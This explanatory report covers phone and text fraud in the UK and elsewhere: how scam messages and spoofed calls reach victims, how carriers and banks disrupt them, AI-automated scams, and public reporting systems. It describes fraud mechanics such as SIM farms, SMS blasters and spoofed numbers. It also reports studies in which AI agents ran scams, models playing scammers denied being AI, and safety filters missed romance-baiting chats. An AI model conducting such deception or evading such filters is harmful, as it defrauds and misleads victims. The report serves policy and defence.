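# Coordinated takedown of telephone and messaging fraud at national scale, and its use against AI-run scams

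## How a scam call or text reaches its victim and who can interrupt it

Telephone and messaging fraud uses calls and texts to trick people into sending money or giving away passwords and codes that let a criminal take it. The criminal usually poses as a person or organisation the victim has reason to trust, such as a bank, a tax office or a son with a new phone. According to the UK Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), over two-thirds of cases have an international element, and many of the gangs abroad work from organised call centres or guarded compounds.

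Scam calls, texts and stolen money all pass through ordinary companies, so countries have tried to stop scams by getting those companies and the police to act together. They pool reports from the public, block traffic in the phone networks, shut down numbers and websites, and freeze accounts. Gangs have begun to use AI to write messages and clone voices, and it is unclear how well these measures would work against a scam operation run largely by AI.

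Helen Marsh, an invented customer of an invented British bank called Northgate, gets a text on a Tuesday morning that appears to come from the bank. It mentions a direct debit she never set up and gives a link for cancelling it. The link opens a copy of the bank's website, where she types in her name, phone number and card details. Around noon a man rings from a British mobile number, says he works in Northgate's fraud department and reads part of her card number back to her. He tells her that somebody inside the bank is emptying accounts. She moves £9,400 to a "safe account" while he stays on the line, and by two o'clock the money has left that account too. This sequence is ordinary. *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), a policy statement by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, uses much the same chain of text, fake website, call and request for payment to illustrate a fraud.

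### The text

Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026) explains that mobile networks carry texts in two main ways and that gangs exploit both. A person-to-person text goes from one SIM card to another, and mobile operators are typically the only companies that handle it. Operators cap the number of texts a single SIM can send, so a gang needs many SIMs to send texts in bulk. It buys or steals them (often pay-as-you-go cards, for which operators ask buyers fewer questions) and puts them in a SIM farm, a device that holds tens or hundreds of cards and sends texts through them. A British law of April 2026 makes it a crime to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. Operators can also look for the typical pattern of a few cards texting many strangers, and cut those cards off.

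A SIM farm's texts normally show a phone number as the sender. That suits the "Hi Mum" scam, in which the sender claims to be a child with a lost or broken phone, but it works less well for posing as a bank. Helen's text came by the business route, which surgeries use for appointment reminders and banks for overdraft notices. A business signs up with a messaging provider, which hands its texts to an aggregator, a wholesaler of text delivery. That aggregator may have a contract with Helen's mobile operator, or it may pass the texts to a bigger aggregator that has one. More than thirty aggregators had direct contracts with UK operators in May 2024. Nine aggregators sampled by Ofcom reported receiving traffic from at least 500 other companies between them.

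On this route the sender can show a name instead of a number. Unless a company in the chain checks this name against the customer's identity, a gang can send as "HMRC" or "Northgate". Phones group messages by sender, so the forged text can appear directly beneath the bank's real ones.

The gang gets an account by posing as a legitimate business or taking over the account of a real one. The messaging provider therefore has the best early chance to stop Helen's scam, because it holds the customer's documents, sees the sender name and wording, and can refuse the customer. Helen's operator, at the far end of the chain, also sees the name and wording but may know nothing about who the customer is. It can still stop a text that contains a link or phone number people have already reported. Ofcom worries that the careful companies in this chain achieve little while the gang can still find a careless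 one further down. The gang can also bypass the chain with an SMS blaster, a false base station that sends texts straight to nearby phones without passing through any operator's filter.

The fake website comes between the text and the call. Its hosting company can remove it once someone reports what the site is for.

### The call

The phone company that starts a call for its customer is the originating carrier. The company that serves the person being called is the terminating carrier (to "terminate" a call here means to connect it). If the two have no direct link, one or more transit carriers pass the call along, sometimes through several countries.

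Carriers learn which number is calling which through signalling protocols, usually SS7 on the traditional phone network and SIP for internet calls. Neither checks that the caller has a right to the number. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated calls in 65 countries, traces this to SS7's origins in 1970, when everyone assumed that only trusted carriers would connect calls. On the traditional network, a carrier could at least identify a customer by the wire to the local exchange. But an office switchboard on such a wire could already change the number it sent out, and according to *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), a paper on caller verification, later networks do not validate a false number once it gets past the originating carrier. Internet calling made it easier to show a false number, because a caller needs only an account with a provider, not a wire.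 The Home Office lists internet calls among the tools gangs use to hide their location and show British numbers.

Spoofing shows the recipient a false caller number or sender name, and it uses a feature that also has legitimate purposes. A British call carries two numbers. Carriers use the Network Number to identify where the call entered the network, and the recipient sees the Presentation Number. The two are usually the same, but they differ when, for example, a call centre rings on behalf of several businesses or a firm wants every branch to show one freephone number. A carrier that blocked every mismatch would block these callers too.

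Carriers along the chain have different duties to check the caller's number. Under Ofcom's *CLI Guidance* (2026), which covers caller numbers ("calling line identification"), the originating carrier must show a number from its own range or get the customer's assurance that they have permission to use it. For a call from abroad, the first UK company to receive it has this duty. Transit and terminating carriers can check that a number has the right format, comes from a range in use, and is not on the Do Not Originate list, a register of numbers that banks and public bodies use only to receive calls. They cannot currently tell whether the number belongs to the person calling. To make this possible, some countries, including the United States and Canada, have carriers sign calls cryptographically.

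Helen's caller is abroad. His carrier passes the call through intermediaries to an international gateway provider, the company that brings it into Britain. The gateway provider sees a number beginning +447, the prefix for UK mobiles, which could belong to a tourist ringing home. When a tourist calls from a 4G or 5G network, the call normally travels back through their own British operator, which knows its customers and routinely checks the number. Calls that start on a 2G, 3G or fixed-line network can bypass that operator, and the gateway provider may then have no way to check the number. In figures Ofcom collected from the mobile networks in early 2026, incoming calls with +447 numbers were about six times as numerous as the calls the networks knew to be genuine, with estimates for single networks ranging from four to thirteen times. Some of the surplus is legitimate, because companies also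 sell "virtual" mobile numbers that work from anywhere, and nobody can yet reliably separate those calls from ones with forged numbers.

A scam gang has reason to make its calls show a British mobile number, because people say they are more likely to answer them. In an Ofcom survey in February 2026, 24% of UK phone users said they were likely to pick up a call from a British mobile number they did not recognise, against 8% for a foreign number with an unfamiliar country code.

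A gang can also use real British numbers instead of forging them, discarding each after a while. The Home Office concedes that identity checks on buyers are minimal. A provider can cancel a number that the gang rents, but if the gang is displaying a number that belongs to Northgate or a plumber, cancelling it cuts off the bank or the plumber, and the gang picks another.

### The conversation and the payment

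Once Helen answers, the phone companies can learn little about the call. Her carrier has the number shown, the time and the length of the call, but it does not normally listen to what people say. If the caller moves her to a messaging app such as WhatsApp, the carrier no longer gets even those details, and the app's operator becomes the company that can see some of the activity.

The caller tries to frighten the victim and keep her from checking the story. Lloyds Bank (2026) reports that callers tell victims their money is at risk and must be moved to a "safe account". In some cases, they also say that the victim's own bank is part of the fraud and coach the victim on what lie to tell if a genuine employee asks about the payment. This coaching undermines the bank's simplest safeguard, which is asking the customer. The voice may be human or machine-generated, and generating one is getting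 easier. Voice cloning and number spoofing are separate deceptions, but a gang can use both in one call.

Northgate itself first becomes involved at this point, when it sees a customer log in from her usual phone and send a large sum to a new payee. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, separates unauthorised fraud, in which a third party makes the payment without the account holder's consent, from authorised fraud, in which the account holder is tricked into making it. Helen's payment is authorised fraud. If the man had talked her into reading out a one-time passcode and then spent her money himself, it would have been unauthorised, though the phone call might have sounded much the same.

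The bank can compare the name she typed with the name on the receiving account, show a warning, or hold the payment. UK Finance thinks name checks and warnings work better in cases like Helen's, where a criminal redirects money meant for a genuine payee, than in investment scams, where the victim believes in the payee and is likely to go ahead regardless. That seems right, but a caller who is still on the line can explain away a mismatched name. Branch staff sometimes notice signs that an app does not detect. In a case from April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing firm £16,000 returned to their branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, under a scheme that trains branches to do this, and officers arrested both roofers.

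The "safe account" is a mule account, a bank account used to pass on stolen money. Some holders know this, but others are deceived. Westpac, an Australian bank, gives the example of a romance scammer who asks the victim to receive a "salary" in their own account and send it on. The £9,400 goes from the first mule account to accounts at other banks, perhaps in smaller amounts, and may end up withdrawn from a cash machine or converted to digital currency. Each receiving bank can see money arrive from a stranger and leave within minutes, and can freeze whatever is still there.

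### Takedown, blocking and the rest

Officials and companies use "disruption" loosely. UK Finance counts 12,438 money mules "disrupted" in 2025, but a reader cannot tell from that number whether accounts were closed or people were arrested. Here disruption means any action that interrupts a scam operation or raises its costs, and the main kinds affect Helen's gang quite differently.

| Action | What happens | In Helen's case | What the gang still has |
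|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | The company that provides a number, website or account removes it | The hosting company deletes the fake bank site | Its callers, and any card details it has already collected |
| Blocking | A carrier stops a call or text before it reaches the recipient | Her operator recognises the link and drops the text | The site, and everyone else on its list |
| Freezing | A bank stops money from leaving an account | The mule's bank holds the £9,400 | Its other mules, and earlier takings |
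| Arrest | Police detain members of the gang | Local police raid the call centre | Any organisers and accounts elsewhere |

The table leaves out deterrence because any of the actions in it might deter people from starting or continuing a scam. Deterrence is hard to observe because the calls it prevents are never made. The Home Office describes criminals as drawn to fraud because they see low risk and high reward, which suggests that deterrence is currently weak.

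Labelled calls are hard to classify in this scheme. T-Mobile, an American mobile operator, displays "Scam Likely" when it judges an incoming call to be a probable scam, but the phone still rings and the customer decides whether to answer. Customers have to turn on a separate setting to block such calls. The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, notes that phone companies may enrol customers in blocking automatically as long as they can opt out. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, also treats labelling and blocking as separate services. A carrier that counts labelled calls as blocked when they still connect therefore overstates its blocking total. Labelling can still count as disruption if enough people heed it, because the gang then has to place more calls for each conversation.

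Ofcom's next measure against foreign callers is of the same type. From July 2027, when a call from abroad shows a +447 number, Ofcom expects the first UK provider to handle it to withhold the number, unless the call arrives by a route that verifies it. Helen's phone would still ring but show no number. She would lose the false reassurance of a UK mobile number, but would still have to decide whether to answer. In Ofcom's survey, 17% of people said they were likely to answer a withheld number.

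### Why nobody sees the whole of it

Each record that Helen's scam leaves behind looks harmless on its own. A messaging provider has a new business customer. A gateway has a call from a British mobile, one of a great many that day. Northgate has a payment that its customer made on her own phone, and another bank has a deposit. The combination reveals the scam: a text with a strange link, then a long call from an unverified number, then a large transfer to a new payee during that call. No company holds all three. Helen does, more or less, but she doesn't know what they mean until afterwards, and she never sees the carriers or the mules. The Home Office makes the same complaint about the country as a whole. It says that public bodies and companies each have their own view of fraud, with no shared picture in real time, so joint action comes late or works less well.

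Tracing the money poses the same problem. Mastercard's *The Rise of the Mule* describes a trial in which analysts combined payments data from 12 financial institutions to trace suspected mules through successive "generations" of accounts. A single bank would have seen only its own accounts and those that exchanged money with them directly. Mastercard sells this kind of analysis, so the example does little more than illustrate the idea.

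Police also depend on records held by others. In January 2026, intelligence from Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, led to the address of a scam centre in Nigeria. Nigerian police raided it within days, with support from Britain's National Crime Agency.

Legal responsibility is also divided. Ofcom oversees calls and texts under one Act and messaging apps under another. Its general rules for the industry do not cover messaging providers that only pass on customers' texts and run no communications service or network of their own. A foreign carrier that originates a call or text may not be subject to any British authority. In 2026 the British government set up an Online Crime Centre so that police, intelligence agencies, banks, phone companies and technology firms could work together using shared data. Companies are still unsure how much data the law lets them share, and the Home Office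 has opened a call for evidence on this.

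## What AI automation changes in scam operations

The man who phoned Helen Marsh and coaxed her into moving £9,400 could talk to only one person at a time, and his gang first had to find him, train him and either pay him or stop him leaving. With software, a gang could run as many calls at once as it could afford. Most of what people call "AI scams" is much less automated than that.

Scam gangs most commonly use AI for writing, such as translating a message into Portuguese or making a fake bank text more convincing. They also use cloned voices and faked video to impersonate a victim's daughter or a celebrity recommending an investment, but people still plan these scams and usually run them. Some gangs have AI draft an operator's replies, so that one person can keep more chats going in languages they don't speak. AI can also hold the whole conversation, from the greeting to the request for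 money. A scam is AI-run when AI systems, rather than people, conduct most of the conversations with victims.

A gang that uses AI only to translate, clone voices and draft replies still needs a room full of people, which police can raid. An AI-run scam needs far fewer people, and they don't have to work in the same place.

Criminals can already get tools that automate phone scams. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes a kit called Balonx, which researchers at the security firm Group-IB found. One of its modules phones victims as "Carolina", a fictitious bank employee, and a language model conducts the whole conversation through a synthetic voice. The kit's existence does not show how many people it has called or whether any of them paid.

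### Inside the scam compounds

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how gangs use AI day to day. It covers romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends somebody by text for weeks or months and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five scam victims and 145 insiders, mostly from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them as trafficking victims, and 30 were more senior (team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists). The researchers recruited through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and interviewed only people who were physically safe, so the sample probably leans towards those who got out.

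The compounds split the job into stages. Junior workers send opening messages, such as a text to a "wrong number", and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They spend weeks building trust with the rest. Once a victim trusts them, they must hand the chat to a senior colleague, who extracts the money.

The researchers used staffing data and floor plans sketched by trafficking victims to work out who did what in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. About 87% of the staff, or 260 people, worked on opening messages and building trust. This figure covers only one division, and it measures the share of staff doing scripted text conversation that AI might be able to take over, not how much of that work AI already does.

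AI had taken over much less of the work. From late 2024 the researchers added questions about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish rough drafts, translate messages into languages such as Arabic and Italian, and draft replies based on the chat so far. Managers warned them against using Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described anything closer to automation, such as AI-written openers or one worker using AI to answer several victims at once.

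Nobody reported a compound that had handed the whole trust-building stage to AI, let alone a complete scam. The insiders said the main reason was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. They also said bosses consider the final stage too critical to leave to a machine. Gressel and colleagues still expect the conversations to become fully automated, because prices are falling and police pressure on the compounds is growing. That forecast is reasonable, but their interviewees described a labour-intensive business whose workers use AI as a very good writing aid.

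### Persuasion in controlled studies

To test whether AI could do the trust-building, the same researchers ran an experiment. Participants believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online, and chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed an agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI got 46% to do so, compared with 18% for the human. Participants also scored the AI higher on standard trust questionnaires and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

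Only 22 people finished, so these percentages represent about ten people who obeyed the AI and four who obeyed the human. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people obeyed both. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. With less overlap, that figure rises to between 7% and 18%. The evidence for a difference in trust scores is stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007).

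The comparison has other weaknesses. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the researchers think real scammers would do better. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some of the gap may come from the apps. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, the rest had agreed to chat every day, and installing an app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The study does show that an AI can keep up a human persona for a week with people who don't expect an AI, and that they may like it at least as much as a person with little training.

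Phone calls are harder for a machine because it has to answer quickly. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested a bot that phoned 240 volunteers playing the secretary of an invented company. Each volunteer took three calls, and in one of them the bot tried to get the chief executive's direct number, a password or a social security number. It succeeded with 124 volunteers, or 52%. The rate was 77% among volunteers told only to be professional, and 33% among those warned that the company had suffered such calls before and that staff must protect its information. The secrets were fake and nothing was at stake, so these rates are weak evidence of how many real employees would give in. The difference between the groups is more useful because it shows that warnings cut the bot's success by more than half.

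In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) had 4,100 American adults each hear or read one scam call and say whether they would comply. None of the calls was live, and some used AI voices while others used human ones. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The highest figure, 36%, was for a call from a relative in distress in a cloned voice. These figures include people who said only that they might comply, and people may respond differently to a real call than to an imagined one. The comparison between voices is more reliable, and it found that the best synthetic voices did about as well as the human ones. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured.

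In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) emailed 101 people and counted who clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for messages that AI researched and wrote by itself, the same as for messages by human experts, and 12% for a control group's emails. Adding a human to help the AI raised the rate only to 56%, a negligible difference in groups of about 25.

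A working paper summarised by AI Directory, a website about AI products, provides evidence on the other side. It compared AI and human callers chasing overdue consumer loans. The AI understood people and answered their questions, but it was substantially worse at getting them to pay, and its calls were about 31 seconds shorter. Borrowers who already know they owe the money are not much like Helen. Still, this is the only one of these studies in which the caller asked people to part with their own money, and the only one in which the AI clearly did worse.

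An AI-run scam may also have to use what the victim gives it, for example to log in to a bank. Biometric Update reported in October 2024 on researchers who tested this with voice agents on real websites. The agents completed 36% of the scams overall, with rates from 20% to 60% depending on the type. A bank transfer took 26 actions. Models have improved a great deal in the two years since, so current agents would probably complete more than 36%.

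### Recognising a synthetic voice

People could hang up on an AI scam caller if they could tell it was a machine, but listeners in one small study could not do so reliably. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people sixteen short scam openings, half of them synthetic, and asked which were which. The listeners got 37.5% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the researchers had put into both kinds of clip.

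The result below 50% is probably weaker evidence than it seems. The test used only two AI voices and two human speakers, each heard in four clips, so a listener who misjudged one voice was likely to get all four of its clips wrong. The clips lasted no more than 15 seconds, and listeners could not ask the caller questions.

However, the larger survey of 4,100 Americans supports the same conclusion. Participants correctly identified AI voices about 70% of the time, but recognised human voices as human in only 24% to 46% of cases. People had become suspicious of everybody. Frequent AI users were no better at spotting AI voices than people who had never used AI.

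People seem to detect AI more easily in live conversation. After Figueiredo and colleagues told their volunteers that the callers had been bots, 82% said they had recognised it at once or after a few exchanges, though some of that will be hindsight. In the romance-baiting experiment, 20 of 22 people identified the AI partner once they knew there was one, but nearly all of those who had voiced doubts during the week had dismissed them. The 2024 bot also replied slowly and tended to interrupt, which newer voice systems do less.

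Recognizing a bot may not protect people. If 82% of the 240 volunteers spotted the bot and 52% gave it the secret, at least a third did both. Many honest companies now use automated callers, so someone who notices a synthetic voice may assume that their bank uses one too.

### What a conversation costs

Figueiredo and colleagues also found that a scam call lasted 109 seconds on average and cost 38.5 US cents: 27.7 cents for the synthetic voice, 6.5 for the language model, 3.2 for the phone line and 1.1 for turning the victim's speech into text. Dividing this by the success rate gives a cost per successful call of 50 cents with the least cautious volunteers, where the success rate was 77%, and $1.16 with the most cautious.

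Whether this is cheap depends on which callers the AI replaces. The table compares the measured AI price with the cost of two kinds of human caller. The other figures assume that a person gets through twelve conversations an hour, that a worker in a compound costs the gang $2 an hour to house, feed and guard, that a hired American costs $20 an hour, and that one conversation in 200 ends in a payment whether the caller is a person or an AI. The last row assumes that the price of synthetic speech falls by 90% and nothing else changes.

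| Who talks to the victim | Cost per conversation | Cost per victim who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Worker held in a compound | $0.17 | $33 |
| Hired worker at a US wage | $1.67 | $333 |
| AI at the prices measured in 2024 | $0.39 | $77 |
| AI with speech at a tenth of that price | $0.14 | $27 |

On these assumptions AI is cheaper than any worker who costs more than $4.62 an hour, but the compound is cheaper still. With cheap speech the threshold falls to about $1.63, and AI becomes cheaper than the compound. This fits what the insiders said about trafficked labour, and suggests that the answer could change quickly. The answer also depends on the assumption that AI callers are as persuasive as people. If they close only half as many victims, as the debt-collection result suggests they might, the $77 becomes $154.

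Heiding and colleagues made a similar calculation in their voice study, with a more alarming result. Human callers paid US wages would lose about $27 an hour, while the better AI voices would earn between $1 and $3. But few gangs pay US wages, so the comparison overstates AI's advantage. The AI profits are also small. The researchers estimated that such a system would cost about $16,000 to build, and the most profitable voice would need 226 days of non-stop calling to earn that back.

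Cheaper conversation matters little for a scam like the one on Helen. A gang that takes £9,400 from one victim can afford $33 or $333 of conversation, and is more likely to run short of mule accounts or usable phone numbers. The saving matters more for scams that take small sums. A scam that takes $150 from each victim is not worth running with a $333 labour bill but is worth running at $77, so automation could lead gangs to pursue victims, languages and small sums they now ignore.

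### How much fraud uses AI

The best-known count of AI-related complaints comes from the United States. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It is the first edition to track AI separately, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Of about 1,009,000 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2%) mentioned AI. Those complainants lost $893 million, or 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

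The breakdown below, by type of crime, is more informative. Its totals come from the FBI's summary and its AI figures from PPC Land. Business email compromise is fraud in which the criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses where the complainant mentioned AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
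| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Tech and customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 4% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in the FBI's AI count. Much of this may come from faked celebrity videos that draw victims in, rather than from machines that talk to them, but the FBI does not separate the two.

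SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news report on the same figures, calls the $893 million a floor because the centre tagged a complaint only if the person who filed it mentioned AI. Victims who exchange messages with a language model often don't know it. The true figure is very likely higher, especially if it includes every scam message polished by a chatbot. "Floor" is a little too strong, though, because some complaints could be tagged when no AI was involved. Complainants can mistake humans for AI, as Bhatti's listeners did with human callers, and a complaint about a fake trading site that advertises an "AI trading bot" could be tagged even if the site used no AI.

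Cloned-voice scams show the sharpest contrast between laboratory results and reported losses. The relative-in-distress call had the highest compliance of any scam that Heiding and colleagues tested. In the FBI's figures, distress scams with an AI element cost victims a little over $5 million in 2025, about 0.6% of all AI-related losses. Victims may not report these calls, or may never realise that the voice was a clone. Gangs may also make few of them, because they need a recording of the right person and a way to reach the right relative, and because a frightened parent may believe a stranger's voice on a bad line anyway.

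Surveys of the public give much higher figures. CXM's *AI Turned Phone Fraud into an Arms Race the Carriers Are Losing* reports a 2026 survey by Hiya, a company that sells call protection, in which over 25% of Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year, which would be tens of millions of people. But if people cannot tell synthetic voices from real ones, they cannot reliably report whether they received such a call, so the survey is better evidence of worry about deepfake calls than of how common they are.

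Singapore's authorities have described AI scams but have not measured them in this way. In August 2026 Senior Minister K. Shanmugam warned of rising AI-enabled and internet-enabled scams, although the number of cases had fallen (Yusof, 2026, *Internet-enabled scams and AI pose challenges, Shanmugam says at MHA scholarship event*, Straits Times). Two months later, the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Fake Advertisements Of AI-Generated Police Officers* (2026) warned of Facebook advertisements in which AI-generated officers promoted fraudulent services for recovering money lost to scams. AI has made the impersonation more convincing, but the trick predates it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the FBI received over 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, including some about fraudsters who posed as staff of its own complaint centre.

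None of these sources measures how many scams are AI-run. The interviews, the kit that Group-IB found and the complaint figures are consistent with a small share in 2025 that has grown since. They are also consistent with a larger share, if victims often do not notice that a scam is AI-run.

### Account bans and models nobody can withdraw

The workers in the compounds type into ChatGPT, and the Balonx kit depends on OpenAI's models and the voice company ElevenLabs. OpenAI and ElevenLabs could cut off these users. Banning an account is a takedown, and as with taking down a phone number or a website, the first difficulty is noticing the scam.

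Filters that check messages one by one are poor at detecting scams that work by building a friendship. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting chats, had experts check a sample, and ran the chats through three filters that AI companies offer to developers. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had flagged 97.6% of chats from tax scams and 75.6% of those from online-shopping scams, but it flagged only 2% of the romance-baiting chats, and for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, also for the wrong reasons. For example, it classified a message about finding someone's awkwardness endearing as harassment. Google's Perspective did no better. The OpenAI and Google filters look for abusive language, not fraud, and friendly messages asking how someone's day went aren't abusive. The researchers also had three companies' models play the scammer and asked them whether they were AI.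 None of the models ever said yes.

A company that hosts a model can see patterns across messages, such as one account carrying on forty romances under the same name. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published reports about accounts they had banned for scam work. OpenAI's covered scam operations in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and Anthropic's included a Telegram bot that offered the company's Claude model to romance scammers. The reports are useful for learning what gangs do with AI, but as a measure of success they have the same flaw as counts of blocked calls, because a gang that loses an account can open another or switch companies.

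A gang can also stop using a company's service altogether. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and run on their own computer, where no provider sees the chats and there is no account to ban. With the technology of early 2024, Smith (2024), an analyst at the security firm CyberCX, and his colleagues built an automated system for scam phone calls using only openly available models and consumer-grade hardware. Nobody can recall those models, as he points out, so from now on a determined gang can do at least what the models made possible in 2024.

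The compounds were not running their own models when Gressel and colleagues interviewed their staff, presumably because ChatGPT was better and easier to use. Bans by AI companies therefore probably hinder the gangs somewhat today. If the companies became strict enough to be a serious nuisance, the gangs would have more reason to run their own models, which the companies could not monitor.

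## Crowdsourced reporting of scam calls and messages

No AI company can cut off a gang that runs its own model, but the gang's texts and calls still have to reach people's phones, and those people can report them. A report can give a carrier information that its own records lack, such as what the caller asked for. However, someone has to receive the scam, recognise it and make the effort to report it before the report can help anyone else.

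### Where a report goes

Suppose a man in Leeds gets the fake Northgate text an hour before Helen Marsh does. He has no account with Northgate, so he knows it is a scam and forwards it to 7726 (the digits spell SPAM on a phone keypad). According to Ofcom, these reports go to the mobile operators. Formal complaints go to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

The man's operator can block the link, which only the gang uses, but it can't sensibly block the sender name, because the real bank uses it too. Under Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers and protect consumers and businesses* (2026), operators must collect scam links and numbers from their customers and from anti-fraud organisations, and stop texts that contain them. If Helen is on another network, the man's report protects her only if her operator also gets the link.

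People can also report a call by texting the caller's number to 7726. They usually cannot forward messages from WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal to 7726. Ofcom's *What to do about a scam call, text or message* (2026) tells people to report those messages inside the app, so the reports don't reach the phone company.

Australia has a similar short number, 7226, which spells SCAM. Telstra, the country's largest phone company, has software and staff check the texts that customers forward there, and says it can block further copies within seconds of confirming a scam. Australians can also fill in a form at Scamwatch, a government reporting service. According to Scamwatch's *How the National Anti-Scam Centre uses scam reports*, staff pass information to police and other agencies, to the companies whose services the scammer used, and to an exchange through which banks look for scam accounts. Scamwatch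 asks people whether they agree to this sharing.

Reports to Scamwatch give carriers few phone numbers to act on. According to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), Scamwatch received 200,675 reports in 2025, and the centre referred 4,246 phone numbers and 921 sender names to phone companies. That is one number for every 47 reports. Many reports concern websites or social media, and many probably repeat the same number, so the ratio is not a failure rate. Still, Scamwatch looks more useful for spotting trends and warning the public than for stopping a particular text. Australia's telecoms regulator, ACMA, also gave carriers anonymised data on scam calls to guide their blocking, according to its *Action on scams, spam and telemarketing* (2026).

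ScamShield, a Singapore government app, lets users check and report suspicious numbers, messages and links, and can block calls from numbers on a police list.

In the United States, people can report an unwanted call to the FTC. The form requires the caller's number and the date, and offers 16 categories for the type of call. The FTC publishes the complaints as a data feed that any carrier or app developer can download, and leaves the blocking to them.

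Truecaller, a caller-identification app with 500 million active users by the company's count, works without phone carriers' cooperation. When users report a number, the app can warn other users or block the number on their phones.

### Poland's compulsory patterns

Poland has the most direct link between a report and a block. People forward suspicious texts to the free number 8080, which belongs to CERT Polska, the national computer security incident team. If its analysts judge a text malicious, they write a regular expression, a pattern that fixes some parts of a text and lets others vary, so that it can match every version of a fake parcel notice whatever the tracking number. Carriers' systems download each pattern within five minutes, and the carriers must then block every text that matches. The law behind this took effect in September 2023. Hogan Lovells' *Poland new act on combating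 abuse in electronic communication* (2023) notes that the regulator can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue for not complying. Because one body receives the reports and all the carriers use the same patterns, a report from a customer of one network protects customers of the others.

In 2025, CERT Polska (2026) received 295,169 reports, classed 81,395 of them as malicious and wrote 790 patterns for carriers to use in blocking texts. It estimates that these patterns stopped 1.88 million texts, or about 23 for each malicious report. The average pattern stopped 2,384 texts, up from 1,978 the year before, which CERT Polska takes as a sign that the system is becoming more effective. The comparison is weak because 2025 was the first full year in which carriers blocked texts, so some patterns from 2024 may have stopped few texts only because carriers were not yet using them.

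The number of blocked texts then fell. The 2025 total averages about 157,000 a month, while CERT Polska's monthly summaries for 2026 give estimates of 38,200 for February, 75,900 for March and 6,200 for July. Gangs may have been sending fewer scam texts, or they may have learned to write texts that don't match the patterns. In the second case, more scam texts would be reaching phones and people should be reporting more of them. But only about 1,400 of the 13,000 texts reported in July (11%) were scams, compared with a monthly average of about 6,800 in 2025. So the number of scam texts probably fell, unless people had grown tired of reporting them.

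CERT Polska finds that a growing share of the remaining scam texts contain no link and only try to start a conversation, such as "Hi Mum" texts that ask the parent to reply on another app. Analysts can check a link against their list of malicious websites, but they take longer to judge a text without a link. In July 2026, some gangs sending fake parking fines tried to get around phones' protections against links from unknown senders by asking people to reply to the text or copy the address into a browser.

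### Coverage, delay and accuracy

How much good a reporting system can do depends on its coverage, delay, and accuracy. Coverage is the share of scams that anyone reports. Delay is the time between a scam's first call or message and when a block takes effect. Accuracy is the share of reported calls and messages that are scams.

Delay matters because text campaigns are short and blocking a message doesn't help people who have already received it. CERT Polska finds that gangs usually need no more than 30 to 40 minutes to send at least several thousand texts, and that most visits to a fake website come within 15 minutes of the text.

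Suppose a gang sends 10,000 texts at an even rate over 40 minutes, and one recipient in 500 reports the text five minutes after getting it. The reporting centre waits for five reports, its analyst takes five minutes to write a pattern that matches the text, and carriers take five more to load it. The fifth report comes from around the 2,500th recipient, who gets the text in minute 10 and reports it in minute 15. The block takes effect in minute 25, after 6,250 people have received the text. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

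| Assumption changed | Texts delivered | Texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,250 | 3,750 |
| Half as many people report | 8,750 | 1,250 |
| Software writes the pattern in one minute | 5,250 | 4,750 |
| The centre acts on a single report | 4,250 | 5,750 |
| The gang sends everything in 20 minutes | 10,000 | 0 |

Blocking a sender after a single report helps most, but it would let one mistaken or spiteful person block a shop's texts to its customers. Scammers can also easily respond by sending messages faster.

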